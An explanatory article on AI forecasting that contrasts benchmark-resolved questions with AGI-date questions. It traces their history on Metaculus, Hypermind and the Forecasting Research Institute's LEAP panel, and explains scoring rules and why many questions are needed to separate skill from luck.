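# Near-term, benchmark-resolved questions in AI forecasting

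## What is a benchmark-resolved question, and how does it differ from asking when AGI will arrive?

AI forecasters put probabilities on how fast artificial intelligence will improve. For years their best-known subject was the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Since about 2018, and more often after 2020, some have also made narrower forecasts of the score that the best AI system will reach on a particular test by a particular date. Such a test, called a benchmark, consists of a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the answers, so that people can compare systems.

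In a benchmark-resolved question, forecasters estimate a score on a named benchmark at a stated date, or when a system will first reach a given score. In an AGI-date question, they estimate when a system meeting some definition of AGI will exist.

Many of these questions appear on forecasting platforms. On Metaculus, any registered user can enter a probability for a question, but unlike in a betting market, nobody buys or sells anything. The site combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Other questions go to expert panels, which are chosen groups surveyed at intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel). *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in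 earlier forecasting tournaments.

### From wording to resolution

In December 2021, Matthew Barnett asked Metaculus users how well AI would do on the MATH benchmark by 2025 (*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*). MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions and was released in 2021 by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Each problem has one final answer, so a program can mark a system's answers and calculate the share that are correct. The question belongs to Metaculus' *AI Technical Benchmarks* series, which also covers tests of image recognition and reading.

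Any logged-in Metaculus user can propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording, especially that of the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for what counts as the answer. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. Two people who read them carefully should agree, both before and after the event, on which outcomes count. If the background material on a question page conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence.

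Forecasting begins on the open date. For a yes-or-no question, each user enters a single probability. For a numeric question like Barnett's, each user draws a curve showing how likely they think each possible score is. Users can revise their forecasts as often as they like until the close date. Metaculus hides the community prediction at first so that the first few forecasts do not influence later ones.

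On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. They look up the result in the resolution source, which is the leaderboard, paper or organisation whose published figure settles the question, and enter it. For Barnett's question, the result was 94.8%, with a resolution date of 1 January 2025. If a key assumption of the question had failed, the administrators could have annulled it, closing it without scoring anyone.

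### How a forecast earns a score

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some AI system will pass a given mark on a test by December. The Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if one does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if none does. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Metaculus has also written the formula with a minus sign in front, which makes higher scores better.

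The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the answer is yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it is no. A perfect forecast scores 0.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they really believe. Many natural-looking formulas are not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die and a naive rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the true outcome. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who reports this scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecaster scores higher, with an average of −0.45 against −0.54.

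The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster who turns out wrong had said 99.9% instead of 99%, the Brier score would worsen only from 0.98 to 0.998, while the logarithmic score would drop from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus wants good forecasts of rare and consequential events, so it prefers the logarithmic score. It shows users rescaled versions of that score. The Baseline score gives 0 to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over all outcomes, and the Peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's.

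For numeric questions, the probability of hitting any exact value on a continuous scale is zero, so Metaculus instead takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the answer. A narrow curve therefore scores very well if it is in the right place and very badly if it isn't, though Metaculus limits the penalty by adding a thin, even layer of probability under every curve.

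Percentiles can describe such a curve. In the last community forecast on the MATH question, Metaculus users as a group gave a median of 95.05% for the best score, with one chance in four of a score below 92.9% (the 25th percentile) and one chance in four of a score above 97.15% (the 75th percentile). When an outcome falls at a forecast's 95th percentile, the forecaster had given only a 5% chance to a result that high or higher. If a forecaster's probabilities are well judged, outcomes should land at or beyond that point about once in twenty questions, so a single case proves little. If half the outcomes in a batch of AI questions landed there, the forecaster probably expected too little progress, though the evidence would be weaker than the count suggests because one new model can raise the scores on several benchmarks at once.

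### The wording of the AGI-date question

Sixteen months before the MATH question, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had asked Metaculus users for a date. About 1,800 of them had answered by October 2025. No single test defines AGI, so Barnett built the definition from several. One unified software system must do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test. Judges exchange text, images and audio with the participants, under instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
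- Control robotic hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues that contains nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming tasks, with its first answer to each.

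The MMLU threshold has changed since Barnett wrote it. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) still quoted a version that also required at least 75% in every subject. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, dated 15 March 2026, omits that condition. The new wording is easier to satisfy because one weak subject out of 57 can no longer disqualify a system with a very high average. People who forecast before and after the edit were forecasting slightly different events, but the question will resolve the same way for all of them.

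Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, preserves the earlier text in full, including Barnett's explanation of "unified". The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question or identify the parts of the model car as it works. A combination of separate specialised programs would not qualify. Under that text, the question can be resolved by a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers, or a majority vote of a committee of Barnett and two AI experts chosen by Barnett.

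### What remains to judge, and how long forecasters wait

Two of the AGI-date question's four components are benchmark scores, so the two types of question overlap. They differ in how much someone must judge when the question resolves. For the AGI-date question, Metaculus administrators must rule on whether a Turing test was well designed. Someone must also decide whether a robot assembled the car "satisfactorily" and whether some other task is equivalent to building the Ferrari. Under the question's earlier text, the credibility of a company's announcement could matter too. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these, so a forecaster has to predict the rulings as well as the technology.

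Even the numerical parts can be resolved only if someone runs the tests. Ånestrand complained in early 2025 that most of the best models had no published result on either MMLU or APPS, so a system might meet a threshold for months before anyone could show it.

The MATH question leaves much less open. An administrator needs to find the highest credible accuracy that anyone has published. The question writer still has to decide what counts, including whether a system gets one attempt at each problem or can take a vote over dozens, whether it can write and run code, and whether the figure can come from the company that built it. One sentence written in advance can settle each of these choices, but it is hard to think of one that would settle what "satisfactorily" means.

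Metaculus's rules favour the simpler kind of question. The platform normally rejects questions that would take administrators more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, with exceptions for important ones. It also tells question writers not to give themselves any authority over the resolution. These rules allow a question to be resolved by looking up a test score, but not by a committee that includes its writer.

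A numerical test makes a question easier to settle, but the question resolves quickly only if its writer chooses a near date. Someone who forecast on the MATH question on its first day waited three years for a final score, which is longer than the limit of about two years for a short-horizon question. Other benchmark-resolved questions have taken even longer. In September 2020 the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked when an AI system would reach a set level on MMLU, and the answer came in June 2025.

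The AGI-date question was still unresolved in March 2026. The median forecast had moved from about the middle of 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 in October 2025, then earlier again to September 2032 by March 2026. Until the question resolves, nobody can tell which of those moves brought the forecast closer to the truth. If the March 2026 estimate is right, people who forecast in August 2020 will have waited twelve years for an answer.

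Their reward may also be very small. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score from the open date to the scheduled close date, and if a question resolves early, the remaining time scores zero. This keeps the scoring proper, because otherwise users could raise their scores by predicting an early event at first and changing their minds later. In October 2025, the AGI-date question was scheduled to close on 24 December 2199. Under the rule as written, if it resolved in 2032, about 93% of the period used for everyone's average would score zero.

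The LEAP expert panel has answered both types of question in one survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round of questions from April and May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance at 80% and, if it happens, expected it in 2050.

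Intersubjective resolution means settling a question by what a panel later says instead of by a measured fact. Nobody has to test a system against every occupation, but the panellists are then forecasting one another's opinions.

The same panellists also forecast the longest "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would report by the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, in this case 80%. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which gave an early check on the forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

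### "AI forecasting benchmarks" are something else

An "AI forecasting benchmark" is a test of how accurate AI systems' probabilities are on questions about elections or any other subject, rather than a set of benchmark-resolved questions about AI. In the latest results from FutureEval, which Metaculus runs, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, judged in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on that benchmark (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions.

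People can also forecast how well AI systems will forecast. Metaculus asks when an AI program will be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, and in October 2025 the community's median answer was January 2031.

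## Did forecasting groups really move from AGI dates to benchmark scores?

Metaculus asked its users more than 200 narrow questions about AI progress, many of them about benchmark scores, in two tournaments that began in 2018 and 2020. Other groups later asked their own sets of questions. Forecasters were still asked about AGI dates, and several groups asked the same people both kinds of question.

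Surveys of AI researchers already commonly asked for both near-term and long-term forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a large survey from late 2019, in which researchers forecast near-term milestones and the arrival of "high- or human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do all or almost all tasks that people can do now. Some respondents had made both kinds of forecast before, for a study that Grace and colleagues published in 2018. A milestone isn't always a score on a named benchmark, so these surveys don't mark the start of benchmark-resolved questions.

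### The AI Index tournament

From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus ran a tournament with the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects data on AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk about it by Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus. The organisers used structured interviews to collect and write 100 questions that they expected policymakers to find valuable, and forecasters made 2,700 predictions. Some questions resolved during the tournament, but many were still open when Goldhaber reported on it.

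On the questions that had resolved, the community's average Brier score was 0.146, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. But if 18% of those questions had resolved "yes", a forecaster who knew only that rate and answered 18% every time would have averaged 0.148. So the score shows that the forecasters knew something, but not whether they knew much about AI.

Goldhaber's stated purpose was to produce calibrated forecasts "to guide strategic decisions within the AI field". At the same Stanford workshop, in October 2019, the economist Susan Athey made a more general case for near-term measures. Researchers studying how an education programme affects earnings cannot wait ten years to evaluate it, so they need an early measure that predicts the later outcome. Athey also warned that improving the short-term measure sometimes works directly against the long-term goal, a risk that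 applies to benchmarks as much as to education programmes.

The tournament ran on a separate site, Metaculus AI. In January 2019 its organisers began paying $400 and $200 every two weeks to the two best commenters. *The AI Fermi Prize* (jacobklagerros, 2019) gives the site's mission as "tracking and improving the state-of-the-art of forecasts on AI progress". Even a narrow question about one computer game could depend on people's opinions. The post proposes a rule for settling a question about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which critics had said could perform an unfair number of actions per minute. The question would resolve "yes" if at least half of the critics whose reactions could be found agreed that a newer system no longer had this advantage.

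The organisers knew this was a problem and tried to fix it. *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, by Terraform and Goldhaber, presents a dictionary of AI terms for use in forecasting questions, a council of technical experts to rule on hard cases, and a database of 76 questions with detailed resolution conditions. Jacob Lagerros and Goldhaber made the dictionary through their company, Parallel, together with users of Metaculus AI and with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

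Parallel's *Open Problems* uses "AGI" as its key example of a "big, vague, important" term, and proposes either numbering the competing definitions (AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on) or settling on one. So the people who did most to get near-term AI questions started were still trying to make AGI questions work. They objected to loose wording, and a benchmark score was one way to avoid it.

### The 2020 research agenda

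The clearest argument for specific targets came from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), which contained no forecasts of its own. To learn what researchers in the field should work on, the team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's replies, and then rate the ideas in it. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the ratings. The highest priorities included checking old forecasts (including partly unresolved ones), making forecasts useful for decisions, and judging the quality of performance metrics.

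Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that vague targets may explain the poor record of earlier AI predictions. Most earlier forecasters tried to predict when machines would reach human-level intelligence, but no metric exists for progress towards that. Progress in chess could be measured by ratings. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997.

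Chess is a good example, but only one, and its trend had been unusually regular for thirty years. A field can have an agreed metric and still make sudden jumps that nobody extrapolates. The case does show that a specific target makes a forecast checkable. Anyone could check the 1997 prediction against a chess result, but there was no way to tell in 1997 whether a forecast of human-level AI in 2040 was on course.

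### Open Philanthropy's tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned a larger set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counts 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. The same questions ran in parallel on Hypermind, a company that holds forecasting contests for prize money.

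The tournament opened in December 2020 and shares its name with the research agenda. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the plan was for 30 short-term questions "on the status of AI benchmarks and other indicators", about 30 medium-term questions and about 30 long-term questions. The prize pool was $50,000. The largest share, $20,000, was for the five best forecasters across all three rounds, so it rewarded people for doing well over several time horizons. Another $6,500 was for essays.

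Metaculus wanted a large dataset of AI forecasts over many time-frames to train models that would combine individual predictions in the best way. The combined forecasts would provide "a highly accurate map of the future of AI". The models could learn only from questions that resolved, but those questions didn't have to be about benchmarks. Prieto sorts the questions into four groups, one of which is benchmark scores. The others cover economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, the number of new papers in particular areas of machine learning, and computing power.

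In one benchmark question, users forecast the best score on COCO, a test of how well systems find objects in images, as of 14 June 2021. Thirty-five people made 83 predictions, and forecasting closed about four months before the answer was due. Questions like this are quick to write and easy to settle, but their answers seem unlikely to change government policy.

Prieto also describes an earlier series of questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, which Metaculus ran on a separate part of its site for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. By 2023, 34 of those questions had resolved, 23 with a yes or no and 11 with a number.

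On Metaculus, an organised programme of benchmark questions came before the long-running AGI-date question that people now treat as the older approach. Anyone who thinks that forecasters moved from AGI dates to benchmarks has to explain this order. Barnett wrote the AGI question in August 2020, eight months after the AI Index tournament ended and four months before Open Philanthropy's tournament opened.

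### Did embarrassing misses cause the change?

Two more exercises soon followed. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned six questions from Hypermind. Four were about benchmark scores, including those on MATH and MMLU, and forecasters gave an answer for each year from 2022 to 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Superforecasters and experts answered dozens of questions, with dates from 2024 to 2100, and tried to persuade one another. The tournament focused mainly on the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes, but participants also forecast benchmark scores and the arrival of AGI. For AGI, the organisers asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed.

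The dates don't fit the idea that forecasters took up benchmark questions because they were embarrassed by how badly they had predicted AI progress. Their best-known miss came in 2022, when the top score on MATH far exceeded what Hypermind's forecasters had expected a year earlier. By then, the AI Index tournament had been over for more than two years, and Open Philanthropy had commissioned its questions three years before. The miss was also on a benchmark question, so such questions were already in use.

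The earlier results didn't point towards that sort of embarrassment either. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. When Prieto examined Open Philanthropy's tournament two years later, he found that the benchmark forecasts had been too low, but the organisers had designed the tournament long before anyone could know that.

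Gruetzemacher and colleagues did argue for specific targets partly because decades of earlier predictions about machine intelligence had gone badly. They objected that those predictions were hard to measure as well as wrong, which is a different problem from underestimating a test score, as forecasters did in 2022. The 2022 misses may have drawn more people to benchmark questions, which would be a reasonable response, but they can't explain how those questions began.

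### One-year surveys

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to a general audience, invited the public to forecast AI developments in 2025, and 413 people took part. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces the next edition. The nonprofit writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, and its staff say they found it useful to record their forecasts before the year began and compare them with what happened. The 2026 questions cover benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work. Forecasters had until 25 January 2026 to answer as many as they liked.

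These are strictly short-horizon questions, since they all resolve within about a year. But the 2025 forecasters also gave a date for human-level machine intelligence, with a median of 2030. The AI Futures Project defines this as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the second half of the 2025 survey moved from AI research to wider effects on society. That half included forecasts of OpenAI's "preparedness" scores, the company's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be.

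With such a short window, the timing of each forecast matters a good deal. The organisers of the 2025 survey separately ranked the 138 people who forecast before OpenAI announced its o3 model and the 275 who forecast afterwards, because the later group had already seen a large part of the coming year's progress. One member of the AI Futures Project's staff decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, and kept their own place on the leaderboard anonymous because of this conflict of interest.

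Metaculus meanwhile broadened its AI questions. Besides the *AI Technical Benchmarks* series, which includes the MATH question, it opened *The Future of AI*, a series that draws on a list of important open questions by the consultancy Arb Research. The new series covers frontier models, safety teams at AI companies, and the European Union's AI Act. Many of its questions can be resolved soon and definitively without a test score, so "benchmark-resolved" is too narrow a description of what the platforms were adding.

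### How LEAP works

LEAP, the panel the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, has the widest mix of questions. It launched with more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The institute surveys them every month and plans to continue through 2028.

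The institute says it wants forecasts detailed enough to verify, so that it can see whose predictions are most accurate. It also wants them to be relevant to policy decisions and to represent people who disagree. Panellists explain their answers in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The institute sometimes uses answers from one wave to write questions for the next. For example, it asked panellists to list the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, then turned the most common replies into a resolvable question.

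Few of the early questions count as short-horizon. In the first three waves, panellists forecast whether AI would saturate FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, more than five years later. They also forecast the share of American working hours that would involve generative AI in 2030 and its electricity use in 2040.

In one of its less measurable questions, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI and asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone can be almost certain that a candidate will get 23% of the vote and lose. A forecast benchmark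 score is harder to misread in this way, because few people would confuse a score of 23% on a mathematics test with a 23% chance of passing it.

### AGI dates and time horizons in the same survey

LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered both the arrival of AGI and METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
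|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which a model first reaches 8 hours at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | not reported |
| Year in which they do, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |

METR's result of 8 May allows an early check of the forecasts in the first row. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the previous record. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was only about 20 minutes short of what the experts and superforecasters expected by then. Some panellists may have answered after seeing the new figure.

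The record doubled in eighteen days because METR measured a new model, not because AI became twice as capable in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because staff time is limited, METR may take a while to measure a model after its release or may not measure it at all. Forecasts of the year-end record therefore depend partly on METR's workload.

The AGI answers had no such early test. The experts' uncertainty was also much wider. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065, a range of 26 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also defines AGI in two ways. The main text sets the bar at a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote requires a system that beats "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.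 A system could meet the first standard years before it met the second.

Repeating a distant question can still show how a panel's opinion has moved, though not whether its forecasts have improved. Nine months after the first wave, the institute repeated a question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

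### After the eighth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute did not move steadily from distant questions to near-term scores, because its next two waves turned back to distant outcomes. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists forecast the chance of AI-related catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the tenth, from 16 June to 7 July, they forecast disease deaths and economic growth in 2050 and American life expectancy in 2100 (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). Many of the forecasts in both waves depended on whether AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid.

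Both waves included some near-term questions. Panellists estimated the cybercrime losses that the FBI would report for 2026, and how much money American chatbot users would want to give up AI for a month that year. Neither figure is a benchmark score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that the institute launched in September. The dashboard also tracks long-range risks, but AI models make its forecasts. AI systems also make the forecasts in FutureEval, the Metaculus contest that Wilson reported on in December.

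One question in the ninth wave, which did not depend on a test score, nearly resolved almost immediately. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

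## Does faster scoring make AI forecasters better?

Near-term questions should, in principle, make people better at forecasting AI, because they find out sooner where they went wrong. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that questions about the distant future give forecasters few chances to predict, check the result and improve. Someone who has forecast benchmark scores every year since 2021 has completed that cycle about five times, whereas the people who answered Barnett's AGI question in August 2020 have yet to complete it once.

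Near-term results can also reach people who are still working on longer forecasts. The first results from Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark questions came out in July 2022. Participants in that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were still revising their forecasts for 2024 and 2030 that autumn, so they had time to use the results. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) quotes one participant who cited them as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

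Some evidence suggests that people who study their mistakes forecast better. Sempere quotes Dan Luu's review of other people's long-range predictions, in which Luu found that the more accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from past errors, while the poor ones hardly examined theirs. But people who check their mistakes may also be more careful in general, which could explain their accuracy.

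Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from fast scoring. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for forecasting the next month but may be a bad one for the next twenty years. Sempere gives the example of a worldwide catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening in any year. The chance that none happens in ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, and in that case a forecaster who says 0% every year gets a perfect Brier score, slightly better than the score of one who correctly says 2%.

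### Telling skill from luck

Forecasters can learn from their scores only if the scores reflect skill more than luck, and that takes many questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster leads by 0.07. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster trails by 0.13. On average, the better forecaster gains (0.7 × 0.07) − (0.3 × 0.13) = 0.01 per question, but the standard deviation of that gain across questions is about 0.09.

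Over n independent questions, the average gain has a standard error of 0.092/√n. Statisticians usually want a gain of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. For a true gain of 0.01, that requires (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)², or about 340 questions. With that many, the better forecaster would reach the threshold only half the time, because luck makes the measured gain smaller than 0.01 about as often as larger. Reaching it four times in five takes about 660 questions.

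*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of forecasts to explain why forecasting is "sample-hungry". Each question has only one outcome, which is weak evidence of how likely that outcome was.

Larger differences in skill are much easier to detect. The number of questions needed is 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the true chance and d is the worse forecaster's error, so 84 questions are enough to detect the error of someone who says 50% when the true chance is 70%. This helps to explain why *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* gives a lower figure, on the order of 100 questions, for telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Its author took part in the Good Judgment Project, the research project that identified the original superforecasters, and says the project needed nine months to do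 this. At a true chance of 70%, 100 questions can reveal an error of about 18 percentage points, which seems a reasonable size for the gap between the best forecasters in a large crowd and the rest.

A simulation in Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* covers the whole range of probabilities. In each of 1,000 runs, a perfect forecaster gave the true chance of every event, while others added random errors to it. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of runs, and a forecaster with half as much error, who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat it in about 24%.

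When one reader objected that a difference between two forecasters might not matter if 100 questions can't reveal it, the simulation's author replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter. Measuring whether a forecaster has improved since last year is even harder than comparing the two in the simulation, because last year's questions were different and any change in difficulty adds to the noise.

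One advantage of benchmark questions over yes-or-no questions is that the answer is a number, so forecasters can see in which direction they missed and by how much. If the questions are independent, three results in a row will land above a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only once in 8,000 tries, so a handful of scores could expose a serious error.

### One release can move many benchmarks

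Questions about different benchmarks usually aren't independent. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the record on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 55% to 71.7%, and the record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. Anyone who had expected slow progress was wrong about both for the same reason. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they all depend on the same underlying capability. The correlation is far from perfect, though. The record on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, hardly changed after o3.

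If the gap between two forecasters' scores on one question has a correlation of 0.2 with the gap on any other, n questions provide as much information as n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)) independent ones. Fifty questions are then equivalent to about 4.6 independent questions, and 340 are equivalent to about 4.9. The figure cannot exceed five, however many questions the organisers add.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. With a correlation of 0.05, fifty questions are worth about fourteen independent ones. The relevant correlation is between forecasters' surprises on different questions. A shared rise in scores does no harm if everyone correctly predicted its size, but one unexpected model can make the same forecaster look right, or wrong, about every question.

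The organisers of an annual survey therefore gain little from adding a fifty-first benchmark. They would learn more by repeating the survey after new models had appeared. If questions within a round had a correlation of 0.2 and the rounds were independent, about 73 rounds of fifty questions would provide as much information as 340 independent questions. That is 73 years of annual surveys or six years of monthly ones. In practice, monthly surveys would need more than six years, because one model can hold a record for months and so affect several rounds.

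In other subjects, organisers can write more questions. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in under a week, on everything from court cases to hurricanes, and resolved them within four months. Carefully resolving a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes, even with AI assistance, so resolving 340 would take about 74 hours. That workload is manageable, but there are only so many AI benchmarks to ask about. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities combined 37 benchmarks in January 2026.

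### The first miss on MATH

Steinhardt's Hypermind forecasters made their first predictions in August and September 2021. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared them with the best results that anyone had achieved by 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
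| CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If four forecasts were independent and well calibrated, two or more would miss only about 5% of the time. So even four questions gave some evidence of a real problem, and it was specific to tests of language models. On the altered images, the forecasters slightly overestimated performance.

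The MATH forecast missed by so much largely because of the date the question resolved. Forecasters predicted 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, achieved by Minerva, a language model that Google announced that same day. The previous record was about 7%, so if Steinhardt had chosen 29 June, the forecast would have been a little too high, and the forecasters might have concluded that they should expect less progress. Someone with only one scored question can't tell how much the result depended on the date.

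Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Prizes averaged only about $80 per participant per benchmark, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who forecast on the questions, thought a looser limit might have brought the MMLU result inside his range but probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH record in 2026, with no such limit. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

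In 2021, the crowd predicted that some system would pass 50% on MATH by 2025, and a model did so three years early. Steinhardt would have done no better, since he was surprised that the crowd expected so much.

### A closer second round

Steinhardt responded by publishing his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, giving probability distributions for the record scores on MATH and MMLU at the end of June 2023. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, at the 66th. He judged that the Metaculus community had done slightly better than he had.

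The Hypermind forecasters, however, missed again on MMLU, with the result far outside their range. Their median in July 2022 was only 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that someone could probably reach 74.2% just by combining the methods behind two existing models. Hypermind kept the question open until 14 August, so its forecasters could have read this and raised their estimates. They did better on MATH, where their fairly narrow range contained the answer.

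The forecasts in the second round were better mainly because different people made them. The group that had received a year of feedback on these benchmarks came last in Steinhardt's ranking. The group's final figures may not have reflected all of that feedback. One reader wondered whether the average still included 2021 forecasts that nobody had updated. A participant suspected that uninformed forecasters had made lower forecasts because the site displayed current scores.

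Steinhardt's own record is a better example of learning, since he went from surprise in 2021 to two good forecasts in 2023. But it's only two forecasts, as he acknowledges, and both results depended on the same model. GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of it with extra training on mathematics set the record on MATH. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 by six months, both forecasts might have looked too high.

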